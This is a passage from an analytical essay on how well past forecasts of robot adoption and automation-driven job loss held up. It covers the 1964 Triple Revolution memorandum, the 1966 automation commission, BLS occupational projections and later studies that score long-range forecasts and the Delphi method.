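Most of these results come from years before 2008 or average over the crisis. Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in *Robots at work*, repeated Graetz and Michaels's analysis with newer data and found that robots contributed much less to productivity growth after 2008 than before. They found no sign that robots increased hours worked. If robots now raise productivity less, they also add less output that could create new jobs, which weakens the optimistic argument.

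The Century Foundation, an American research institute, studied more than 250 metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2017, when the number of robots per worker more than doubled. It found little effect on national employment, and small gains for some groups without a college degree. In midwestern manufacturing, however, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of young, less educated people who had a job by 3.5 percentage points, from about 35 percent.

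That is nine times the average local effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for the whole population. A larger effect on the most exposed group is plausible, but one this large may also reflect other problems in the same towns. This group's employment rate rose from about 34 to 45.5 percent in those years because the economy was recovering. The foundation estimated that it would have fallen to about 30 percent without the recovery.

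Most of these studies use data that end by 2017, when the world had about 2.1 million robots. It now has 5 million, and a large share of the new ones are in China, which none of these estimates covers. The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because nearly all of them use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, which have gaps and assume a fixed service life.

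### The number of robots or the effect of each one

Hunt and Hunt erred mainly in the number of robots. Their estimate of two jobs per robot is close to later estimates for manufacturing in the United States and Germany, though it is probably a little low for modern robots if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that each does the work of three people. At three jobs per robot, the 37,000 robots of 1990 would have displaced 111,000 people, which is just inside Hunt and Hunt's range. But the robots of 1990 were slower and less reliable than later ones, so 74,000, or two per robot, is the better guess.

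Their method could not estimate the net effect, and economists still disagree about it. National estimates range from about zero jobs lost per robot in Germany to 3.3 in the United States. For 37,000 robots, that would mean from about zero to about 122,000 jobs lost.

This uncertainty is small next to the errors in the alarming forecasts. At six jobs per robot, the highest of the American estimates, the robots of 1990 would have eliminated 222,000 jobs. The figure attributed to Arthur D. Little was 4 million, 18 times as many. The robot industry's high sales forecasts don't fully explain the gap. Engelberger's forecast of 150,000 robots for 1990, among the highest in the industry, would have meant 900,000 lost jobs at six per robot, less than a quarter of the 4 million.

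## Unemployment, total employment and the mix of occupations

Even by the highest estimates, robots had taken only a tiny share of American jobs by 1990, when almost 119 million people were employed. The forecasters who predicted mass unemployment expected it from automation in general, especially computers, and the best known of them wrote long before the robot boom.

People who argue about automation and employment often mix up three claims: that total employment will fall, that manufacturing employment will fall, and that some workers will end up worse off. Farming shows that an industry can lose jobs, and many of its workers suffer, while total employment grows. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, reports that the number of American farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between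 1947 and 1964, because output per hour rose by 5.7 percent a year while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent. Total employment grew by more than a fifth over about the same period. But many of those who left farming had little schooling, faced racial discrimination, and ended up poor in the cities.

### A warning to the president

In March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson received a memorandum from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling. It dealt mainly with "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers expected such machines to produce almost unlimited amounts with less and less human labor. They argued that because most people need a job to buy things, workers replaced by machines would be unable to buy what the machines made, which would put others out of work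 too. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked.

The committee had some evidence. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before. The official unemployment rate had been at least 5.5 percent since 1960, and the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, it credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It thought automation would soon reach services as well, so private companies would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

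That forecast soon proved wrong. Private payrolls grew from about 48.6 million people in 1964 to about 58 million in 1969, when unemployment averaged 3.5 percent.

The Vietnam War makes this test less reliable than it looks, because military spending rose and the draft took young men out of the labor market. The committee had argued that military and space spending was already holding unemployment down and directly supported 6 to 8 million jobs. But employment kept growing after the war. In 2000, when defense took a much smaller share of the economy than in 1964, unemployment was 4 percent and about 64 percent of adults had a job, up from 56 percent in 1964, with women accounting for the increase.

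### The Commission's arithmetic

The White House replied to the committee that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The commission's 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because his company sold them.

The Commission accepted that machines cost particular people their jobs. It did not accept that they had caused the high unemployment of the years since 1953, and it explained why with some simple arithmetic. If each hour of work produces more, and more people want jobs, total output has to grow fast enough to keep everyone busy:

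output growth needed = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − yearly fall in working hours

The Commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year, the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent, and working hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would therefore have to grow by a little over 4 percent a year just to stop unemployment from rising. The country had seldom sustained growth above 3.5 percent for long.

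Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. Between 1960 and 1965, tax cuts helped output grow by 4.6 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. The rate was 3.8 percent when the Commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

The committee and the Commission roughly agreed on how fast national output had to grow to stop unemployment from rising. The committee's figure was $30 billion a year, which was nearly 5 percent of output and slightly more than the Commission's figure. They disagreed about whether the government could make spending grow that fast. The committee thought that recent years had shown it could not, while the Commission blamed "passive public policy" for the slow growth. Events in the rest of the 1960s supported the Commission's view.

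The committee had also warned that a permanently jobless class was forming. One of the signers argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that fast growth had brought no jobs for the people who needed them most: the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Industries such as steel, cars and clothing were mature, so automation let them meet normal growth in sales with fewer workers.

The Commission's figures for 1965 contradict the claim about unskilled workers. Unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with no more than eight years of schooling, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The Commission compared the labor market to a line of people waiting for work. Employers hire from the front, where the better-educated usually stand, and reach the back only when total demand is high enough that they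 need more workers.

The Commission also wrote that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be at fault, not technology. No unemployment figure could disprove that, but productivity provides an indirect test. If machines were replacing people faster than other employers could hire them, output per hour should grow faster as unemployment rises. In the mid-1970s its growth slowed, while unemployment reached 8.5 percent in 1975 after a jump in oil prices and a severe recession.

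### The Commission's figures for 1975

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made the Commission's projections, which showed employment rising from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, compared five sets of the agency's projections with what happened and found that the 1975 figure was 3.2 percent too high, so actual employment was about 86 million. The forecast ratio is 1.03 for total employment but about 1.2 for the increase since 1964.

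The BLS was much further off on unemployment, which it had not tried to forecast. At the Commission's request, it assumed a rate of 3 percent, which implied 2.7 million unemployed in a labor force of about 91.4 million. The actual labor force was about 94 million, of whom 8 million were unemployed. About half of the difference arose because there were fewer jobs than projected, and the other half because more people looked for work than the BLS had expected. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, found that all four of the agency's labor force projections for 1980 were too low, mainly because the BLS had underestimated how many women would take jobs.

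The BLS forecast 19.7 million manufacturing employees for 1975, about 8 percent more than the 18.3 million factories had by the definitions of the time. But factories had employed about 20.2 million in 1973, before the recession, so the BLS was roughly right about the trend.

The Commission calculated that if Black workers and other minorities kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be two and a half times the national rate. The actual rate was less than twice the national rate, but still about 14 percent.

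### Horses and people

In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused the Commission of avoiding the hardest question. The reviewer imagined a commission on the employment of horses, appointed in 1907. The number of working horses in the United States had risen for as long as anybody could remember, and reached 20 million in 1910. Such a commission would have assumed that the trend would continue and recommended enough government spending to keep the horses employed. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them. Output per remaining farm horse rose sharply in the official statistics, but no government deficit could have kept the other horses employed.

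The example of horses shows that mass technological unemployment is possible even after a long record of rising employment, but not that it is likely. Horses were useful for almost nothing except muscle power, while people who left farms and factories could do other work that machines could not.

Comparative advantage would leave people some work even if machines did everything better, but that work might not pay enough to live on. A horse could still pull a cart in 1950, but the work rarely covered the cost of its feed. The reviewer therefore thought the real issue was how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of machines and land. The Commission had proposed a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not or should not work, and the reviewer thought this could offset the effect of machines on workers' share of income.

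### Leontief and Duchin's model

The economist Wassily Leontief became the best-known user of the comparison with horses. In 1986 he and Faye Duchin published *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, which estimated how many workers the United States would need in 1990 and 2000 if computers and robots spread quickly.

They used input-output analysis, for which Leontief had won a Nobel Prize. The BLS used the same method for its projections, and Rosenthal describes how it works. The forecaster starts with the goods that households, businesses, government and foreign customers will buy, then traces each purchase back through the industries that supply it. A car, for example, needs steel, and steel needs iron ore and coal. The forecaster then divides each industry's total output by its output per hour to get the hours of work it needs.

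A small example shows what automation does in such a model:

1. People want 100 cars. Each car takes 10 hours of work and a ton of steel.
2. Each ton of steel takes 4 hours of work, and the mills use up a fifth of their own output. They must therefore make 125 tons to deliver 100.
3. The total is 1,000 hours for cars and 500 for steel, or 1,500 hours.
4. Robots cut the work on each car to 8 hours, but building and maintaining them takes 100 hours. The new total is 800 + 500 + 100 = 1,400 hours, about 7 percent less.

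Leontief and Duchin projected the demand for workers in dozens of industries and occupations, with assumptions about how fast each would adopt robots, computer-controlled machine tools and office computers. They estimated that with rapid automation, the United States would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 than if it made the same goods with 1980 technology, and over 20 million fewer in 2000, or about 12 percent of the workforce. Factory workers would roughly keep their share of jobs because companies would need people to make the new machines.

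The 20 million was an estimate of how many fewer workers would be needed to make the goods of 2000 with newer machines than with those of 1980, not a forecast of unemployment. Leontief and Duchin kept the list of goods the same whatever the technology, so the calculation left out the extra goods that people buy when prices fall or incomes rise. The number of Americans at work rose from 96 million in 1978 to 137 million in 2000. The main result can't be checked, because nobody can observe how many workers the goods of 2000 would have needed with the machines of 1980.

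They forecast that, if automation was rapid, clerical workers would fall from about 18 percent of the workforce in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent, on a slightly different definition. They were right that office computers would shrink clerical work's share, but it shrank by only a little over half as much as they expected.

### The end of work

Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) revived the prediction of mass unemployment. In a passage that Levy and Murnane (2004) quote in *The New Division of Labor*, Rifkin argued that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers, but that machines were now replacing people in farming, manufacturing and services at once. He said the only growing sector was knowledge work, which would employ no more than a fraction of the "hundreds of millions" who would lose their jobs over the next several decades.

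More than three decades later, there is no sign of losses on that scale. American employment rose from 125 million in 1995 to more than 157 million in 2019, when unemployment was under 4 percent in the United States and between 5 and 6 percent worldwide. Rifkin correctly predicted that knowledge work would grow, but he was wrong that no other work would. Levy and Murnane found that janitors, cafeteria workers and security guards had also come to hold a larger share of jobs.

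Other predictions from the same period had also not come true by 2004. Michael Hammer, a management consultant, expected companies that reorganized around computers to "obliterate" large numbers of management jobs. Neil Rackham, who wrote about selling, expected online shopping to cut sales jobs radically.

Peter Drucker had made a more accurate forecast before the Triple Revolution memorandum. In *The Practice of Management*, published in the 1950s, he predicted that automation would need huge numbers of managers, technicians and skilled workers, and that a shortage of trained people would be the main thing slowing it down.

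### Simon's corporation of 1985

Herbert Simon's forecasts about jobs held up much better than his forecasts of what machines would be able to do, which were decades too early. He wrote an essay for a 1960 volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school, on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay at length.

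Simon applied comparative advantage to office jobs, using invented speeds. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Instead, stenographers nearly disappeared, which shows how much the method depends on knowing where computers' advantage will be smallest.

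Simon thought machines' advantage over people would be smallest in flexible problem solving and in manual work on rough ground. Companies could automate such work either by building a machine that adapts to its surroundings or by changing the surroundings to suit a simple machine. Langlois gives the example of a train, which can cross a continent without being able to climb or steer because people have first laid a smooth track. Car makers also adapted the surroundings to suit their early welding robots.

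From this, Simon predicted that factory and clerical work would shrink as a share of all jobs, without mass unemployment, and that more people would work face to face with others. Levy and Murnane thought his forecast would have won a prize for predicting the future, and Langlois thought it held up "remarkably well".

These verdicts are a little generous because they date from the early 2000s, and the essay was about 1985. According to Rosenthal's figures, clerical employment grew by 57 percent between 1960 and 1975, while total employment grew by 31 percent. Clerical employment still grew faster than the total in the 1980s, so clerical workers had a larger share of jobs in 1985 than when the essay appeared. Simon's forecast was correct by 1985 for factory operators and for service workers, whose numbers grew faster than the total, but the clerical share of jobs began to fall only around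 the end of the 1980s.

One likely reason is that computers made information so cheap that companies wanted more of it and hired people to handle it. Carey and Kasunic (1982), two BLS economists, noted that by 1980 there were also many more jobs for bank tellers and cashiers than the agency had projected, despite talk of a coming "cashless society".

Simon was too optimistic about incomes. In *The Shape of Automation* (1966) he expected the average American family to earn $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century. After inflation, average family income in 2000 was less than half of that. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, attacked the forecast for a different reason. *Automation Anxiety* (2013), a post on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse, quotes his argument that people would surely stop wanting more eventually, perhaps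 before family incomes reached $224,000 in a century's time. Rising productivity would then leave fewer jobs. People have not stopped wanting more so far, but American families are not nearly as rich as Heilbroner assumed, so his argument remains largely untested.

### How accurate the official projections were

The BLS projects how many people will work in each occupation, mainly to help young people choose a career. The table uses Rosenthal's comparison to show the projected and actual percentage changes in the number of jobs over three periods.

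| Occupation group | 1960–75 projected | 1960–75 actual | 1980–90 projected | 1980–90 actual | 1984–95 projected | 1984–95 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 33 | 31 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| Managers | 28 | 27 | 17 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| Professionals | 73 | 73 | 18 | 37 | 21 | 36 |
| Technicians | with professionals | | 32 | 37 | 29 | 29 |
| Sales | 34 | 31 | 22 | 56 | 21 | 31 |
| Clerical | 51 | 57 | 20 | 27 | 11 | 21 |
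| Service | 53 | 47 | 25 | 24 | 20 | 29 |
| Skilled manual work | 33 | 30 | 18 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Operators and laborers | 18 | 11 | with skilled manual work | | 7 | 9 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −38 | −43 | −7 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

A simple rule is to assume that every occupational group will grow at the projected rate for all jobs. For 1960 to 1975, this rule would have missed by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 4 for the BLS. The BLS had an advantage in this period because it published its projections in 1966, when it already had figures up to 1964. For the two later periods, it missed by about 12 and 8 points, compared with 16 and 13 for the simple rule. The BLS projections were therefore useful, but Rosenthal found that they did not improve over time, despite better data and more complex models.

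In its large misses of the 1980s, the BLS mostly overestimated growth in manual jobs and underestimated growth in professional jobs. It expected both to grow by 18 percent, but manual jobs grew by 1 percent and professional jobs by 37 percent. Technology explains only part of this. For example, the agency projected a fall in the number of college teachers because there would be fewer people aged 18 to 24, but colleges enrolled more older students. The sales figures are unreliable because the definitions of several sales occupations changed.

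Other forecasters copied these errors. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, recall that some analysts in the early 1980s expected technology to increase the number of low-skilled jobs relative to skilled ones, partly because of the BLS figures. The reverse happened among the broad groups in the table.

Raymond Donovan, the US Labor Secretary of the time, made the opposite mistake. In a speech that Hunt and Hunt quote, he said that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists. In 1990 production workers still held roughly two-thirds of American manufacturing jobs, and the remaining third included managers, clerks and sales staff. The white-collar share had risen, as Donovan predicted, but only slightly, from about 30 percent in 1980.

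Projections for single occupations were less accurate than for broad groups. They missed the actual number of jobs by 21 to 24 percent on average, and between 72 and 84 percent of them were right about the direction of change. These figures may overstate the agency's accuracy, because Rosenthal could evaluate only occupations whose definitions had stayed the same, which for 1980 to 1990 meant 132 out of 687. Many of the excluded occupations were probably among those that new technology changed most.

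The BLS also predicted too few declines. It projected that only 39 occupations would shrink from 1984 to 1995, but 80 of those it expected to grow shrank instead. After finding this bias, it projected declines in 125 occupations for 1996 to 2006. *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment* (Rosenthal, 1992) had already found that the agency projected average growth for too many occupations and underestimated most of the fast-growing ones.

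The BLS considered office computers more carefully than any other technology. *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) reports that the BLS expected clerical jobs to grow slowly because of them. It was right that many would grow slowly or decline, but several large clerical occupations grew faster than it expected. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri) found that employers cut their use of typists by more than the BLS had projected.

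### Routine tasks and middle-wage jobs

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained much of this pattern by looking at tasks instead of whole jobs. In their account, as in Levy and Murnane's book, computers take over "routine" tasks, meaning those whose rules people can write down, such as bookkeeping or repeating the same movement on an assembly line. As computers become cheaper, employers use them for more of these tasks.

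Computers help people with some other tasks, such as designing a product, managing staff or persuading a customer, by getting them information faster. A lawyer who can search cases in seconds can do more legal work. Computers neither replaced nor greatly helped people in hands-on work such as cleaning a room or serving a meal, which needs eyesight, balance and common sense but little training.

Routine tasks were common in factory and clerical jobs, many of which paid middling wages, so the account predicts fewer jobs in the middle of the pay scale and relatively more at both ends. Levy and Murnane reported that over half of American workers had blue-collar or clerical jobs in 1970 and less than 40 percent by the early 2000s. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that the shift in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between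 1970 and 1998.

Autor argued in *Why Are there Still So Many Jobs* (2015) that automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable, an effect people miss if they look only at the tasks machines take over. Levy and Murnane's example is the secretary, who once mostly typed, took shorthand and handled callers, and later also trained staff and did research online. But only people who can do the remaining tasks benefit, and secretaries still became a smaller share of workers.

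The earlier forecasters saw parts of this change. Simon expected factory and clerical work to give way to face-to-face services, but was not forecasting wages. The Commission projected that from 1964 to 1975 jobs would grow by 54 percent for professionals, 35 percent for service workers and only 17 percent for blue-collar workers. It expected growth in the middle of the pay scale as well as at both ends, because it projected that clerical jobs would grow by more than a third, and it was right about them for that period. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to replace semi-skilled workers and create technical jobs, but their forecast leaves out the growth in low-paid services. None of these forecasters seems to have predicted how much the pay gap would widen. In 1979 the average 30-year-old American man with a college degree earned 17 percent more than one with only a high school diploma. Levy and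 Murnane put the gap at over 50 percent by the early 2000s. Weaker unions and growing imports contributed to this, as well as computers.

### Factory jobs after 2000

The best evidence for the pessimists comes from manufacturing. By current definitions, American factories employed 17 to 19 million people in most years from the late 1960s to 2000. They cut their workforce from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, and had added back only a little over a million by 2019.

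Economists disagree about how much of this was due to automation. The Commission's arithmetic also applies to a single industry, where employment falls if output grows more slowly than output per hour. Machines raise output per hour and imports hold down domestic output, but the two effects are hard to separate because a company losing customers to cheaper imports may automate to survive.

Industrial robots explain only a small part of the loss of manufacturing jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for local areas implies that robots eliminated about 270,000 manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, when manufacturing lost about 3.8 million in total. Other machines and software may have eliminated many more, but nobody counts those machines and software the way the IFR counts robots.

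Imports probably explain more. In 2016 Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated that import competition from China eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing.

Economists who blame automation for the loss of factory jobs point out that factory output kept rising while employment fell. In 2018 Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute showed that most of this growth came from the computer and electronics industry. Statisticians count a faster chip as more output, even if a factory makes the same number of chips with the same number of people. Output in the rest of manufacturing had grown slowly, so there was much less evidence that machines had replaced workers.

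Economy-wide productivity gives mixed evidence on whether automation caused job losses. Zócalo Public Square's *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder*, an opinion article, cites a BLS finding that output per hour grew about 60 percent more slowly between 2005 and 2018 than between 1998 and 2004. If machines had been replacing workers quickly after 2005, productivity should have grown faster. But about 3 million of the factory job losses occurred between 2000 and 2004, when productivity was growing fast, so this argument does not rule out automation as a cause of those earlier losses.

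The pessimists also have a case about people who stopped looking for work, a group the committee had warned was growing. About 3 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for a job in 1964, compared with about 11 percent in 2019, when the share was higher among men without a college degree. Economists also blame disability benefits, prison records and poor health, so machines are at most one cause. The committee expected the jobless to become a much larger part of the country than this, but it had noticed a real problem that the unemployment rate still does not measure.

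## Which forecasters and methods did better

Most American forecasts of robots in use by 1990 were two to four times too high. Forecasts of other technologies may be just as inaccurate. A few researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts and usually found that fewer than half came true.

### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with technical knowledge did at most slightly better than others, and specialists in the subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

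Past robot forecasts fit these findings only in part. Engelberger knew more about robots than almost anyone and still gave one of the two highest forecasts for 1990. But Hunt and Hunt forecast an effect of robots, the number of jobs each would replace, more accurately than the number of robots.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts assembled by Albright for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Automation was not scored as a separate field.

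Albright suggested that computing may be easier to forecast because chips improve at a steady rate. Robots benefit from better chips too, but much of the cost of installing one goes to things like grippers, conveyors and engineering, which have little to do with computing.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for a baffling one. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

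Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, so Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. The quality of their forecasts is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored a wider collection of forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Mullins started with 17 documents, mostly government and United Nations reports, one of which had no forecasts of its own. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team could check 435 of these and dropped 12 with extreme errors, which left 423 for the statistics.

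A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be up to three years early or late.

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **By method** | |
| Extending trends in numbers | 49% |
| Extending trends without numbers | 42% |
| Models | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 17% |
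| **By years ahead** | |
| 10 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 | 33% |
| More than 20 | 37% |
| **By subject** | |
| Population | 41% |
| Natural resources | 40% |
| Technology | 37% |
| Energy | 31% |
| Environment | 30% |
| Economy | 18% |

Two other methods had only seven or eight forecasts each, too few to compare.

### Problems with the scores

Expert opinion did worse than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21 percent of the time, though 58 forecasts were too few to rule out bad luck. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing does not follow from the test, which could only detect methods that did significantly worse than guessing.

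The comparison of methods is also largely a comparison of documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study. The trend forecasts with numbers came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20 percent for a report on farming to 68 percent for one on space technology. This 48-point gap between documents that used the same method is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

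Whether some of RAND's forecasts count as failures also depends on how Mullins's team interpreted them. RAND's experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon. The team took this to mean the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and scored the forecast as off by 42 years. They also scored a 1975 robotics forecast for 1995 as a failure because they judged it had come true in 1961. These two were among the 12 that Mullins left out of the statistics, but the same problem could affect others.

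Mullins found no difference between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than 20, but the shorter forecasts did better relative to random guessing. The allowed error grows with the length of the forecast, which makes distant dates easier to hit by luck. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12 percent of the time for a date ten years away and 32 percent of the time for one 30 years away. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 37 percent of the time, while guesses for dates 21 to 36 years away would have succeeded 23 to 38 percent of the time.

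Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But a timing error can be calculated only for events that have happened, which limited the comparison to 236 of the 423 forecasts. Many of the rest were probably too early, and leaving them out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were. Of the 58 expert forecasts, only 19 could be timed, and those came true an average of six years sooner than predicted.

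Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to score. RAND's panel, for example, expected automation to advance from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but didn't say how many services or what a high-IQ machine was. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, and there is seldom a simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it.

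People who have scored individual futurists also disagree about how accurate they were. Dan Luu judged the futurists' record to be quite bad and disputed more favorable accounts, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Were the robot forecasts unusually bad?

All six American forecasts of robots in use in 1990 would have failed Mullins's test. Hunt and Hunt wrote seven years ahead, for which the test allows an error of about two years, but the number of robots reached their lowest figure three years late. It reached the other five forecasts seven to 14 years late, when the test would have allowed no more than three.

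If the six forecasts had been independent and each had the 37 percent chance of success that Mullins found for technology, all six would have failed only about 6 percent of the time. But the forecasters shared information and sources, so the forecasts were far from independent, and their failures are closer to a single failure, which is not unusual, than to six.

Forecasts of the automatic factory look worse because people kept making them. Merchant's panel expected complete plants under computer control by 1985. In 1997 a team of American futurists predicted that totally automated factories would be common by 2025. One of them, Andy Hines, checked the team's forecasts in 2009 and judged in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that this one "needs a boost" because cheap labor was still plentiful. Such factories were still rare in 2025.

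### Who made the forecasts

The table sorts the main robot forecasts by who made them.

| Source | What they forecast | Years ahead | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot makers and their association | US robots in use, 1990 | 9–10 | 2.0–4.1 |
| Stock analysts | US robots in use, 1990 | 8–9 | 2.5–3.3 |
| Expert panel, 1982 | US robots in use, 1990 | 8 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Expert panel, 1977 | US shipments, 1985 | 8 | 0.5–0.6 |
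| Expert panel, 1977 | US shipments, 1990 | 13 | 2.4–4.1 |
| Researchers (Hunt and Hunt) | US robots in use, 1990 | 7 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Researchers (Tani's main model) | Japanese robots in use, 1990 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Researchers (Tani's main model) | Japanese robots in use, 1995 | 8 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Survey of robot users | Japanese robots in use, 1990 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Survey of robot users | Japanese robots in use, 1995 | 10 | 0.8–1.5 |
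| Robot makers, through UNECE and the IFR | World installations, 2002–2022 | 3 | 0.6–1.4 |

The researchers forecast the number of robots in the United States in 1990 better than the sellers, analysts and panels did, but there was only one forecast by researchers, and it was made last. Tani's forecast for 1990 did well, but it looked only three years ahead. The table has too few independent cases to show that one kind of forecaster is better than another.

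Forecasts for three to five years ahead were much more accurate than those for seven years or more, although the survey of Japanese users was fairly accurate even ten years ahead. The length of the forecast probably matters, because a slump is more likely over a longer period. But most of the long forecasts were also for a young American market growing from a small base, which may have been harder to predict.

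Sellers had a reason to exaggerate, and Engelberger's figure may reflect that. But robot makers have also forecast too little, as American makers did in their production plans for 1984 and the industry did through the IFR in the early 2010s.

More generally, most forecasters lost nothing by being wrong. Muehlhauser found that few long-range forecasting projects had a definite plan to check their results. Hines, a futurist, attributes this to clients, who often own the forecasts and act on them soon after receiving them, so there is little reason to look back. Forecasters who check their own work may also be lenient. Hines's team had predicted that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66 percent of its 1990 level by 2025. Hines rated this "on track" while admitting that it would not happen if present trends continued.

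Unlike most forecasters, the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly publishes its own errors, but its projections still did not become more accurate over time.

### The case against Delphi

Expert panels did no better than individuals at forecasting the American robot market, and the Delphi method itself may be partly responsible. Sackman argued in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND, where the method began, that the procedure produces artificial agreement. After the first round, each participant sees the group's median answer and can easily take it for the correct one. Anyone who keeps disagreeing may also cause another tedious round of the same questions.

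Sackman compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing nearby to compare it with. People who judged the movement alone gave very different distances. When they heard one another's answers, their estimates soon converged, although the light had never moved. First-round Delphi answers can vary as widely. In one survey, estimates of the average value of one kind of electronic payment ran from one cent to $100.

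Sackman thought that participants answered too quickly. In a Bell Canada survey, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organizer that the answers deserved no confidence.

Delphi's supporters often cited an experiment in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators and the Delphi groups did better than groups that met face to face. Sackman objected that the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to follow a rigid timetable. Also, nobody had checked whether extending past figures would have done as well.

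These are good reasons to distrust agreement in a Delphi survey, but they do not show that Delphi forecasts are less accurate than others. Sackman had not scored any for accuracy, and said that the unreliability of most Delphi results had been suggested but not proven. Sackman still recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until researchers had tested it.

The robot panels give some support to Sackman's view. RAND's panel narrowed its range for a machine with a high IQ and moved further from the truth. Conformity was not always the problem, however. Evans and colleagues reported that at the 1977 Williamsburg workshop, answers about what robots needed for each job hardly changed between the first and second rounds. At least six of the 31 participants worked for robot makers, so the panel may have been too optimistic from the start.

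The Williamsburg panel's average forecast for American shipments in 1990 was far too high, but a quarter of the participants correctly forecast 5,000 or fewer. One anonymous participant called all past estimates "far too high", and the new ones too, which was right about 1990 but wrong about 1985. A reader in 1978 had no way to know when to trust that comment over the average.

### Starting from older technologies

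Mullins's results support forecasting by extending trends, but the American robot forecasts show that the choice of trend matters. Conigliaro estimated that American robot sales grew by about 45 percent in 1981, while by Hogge and Cutchin's count, American makers' shipments nearly doubled. Forecasters who relied on those boom years did badly, and a longer record of a similar technology would have been a better guide.

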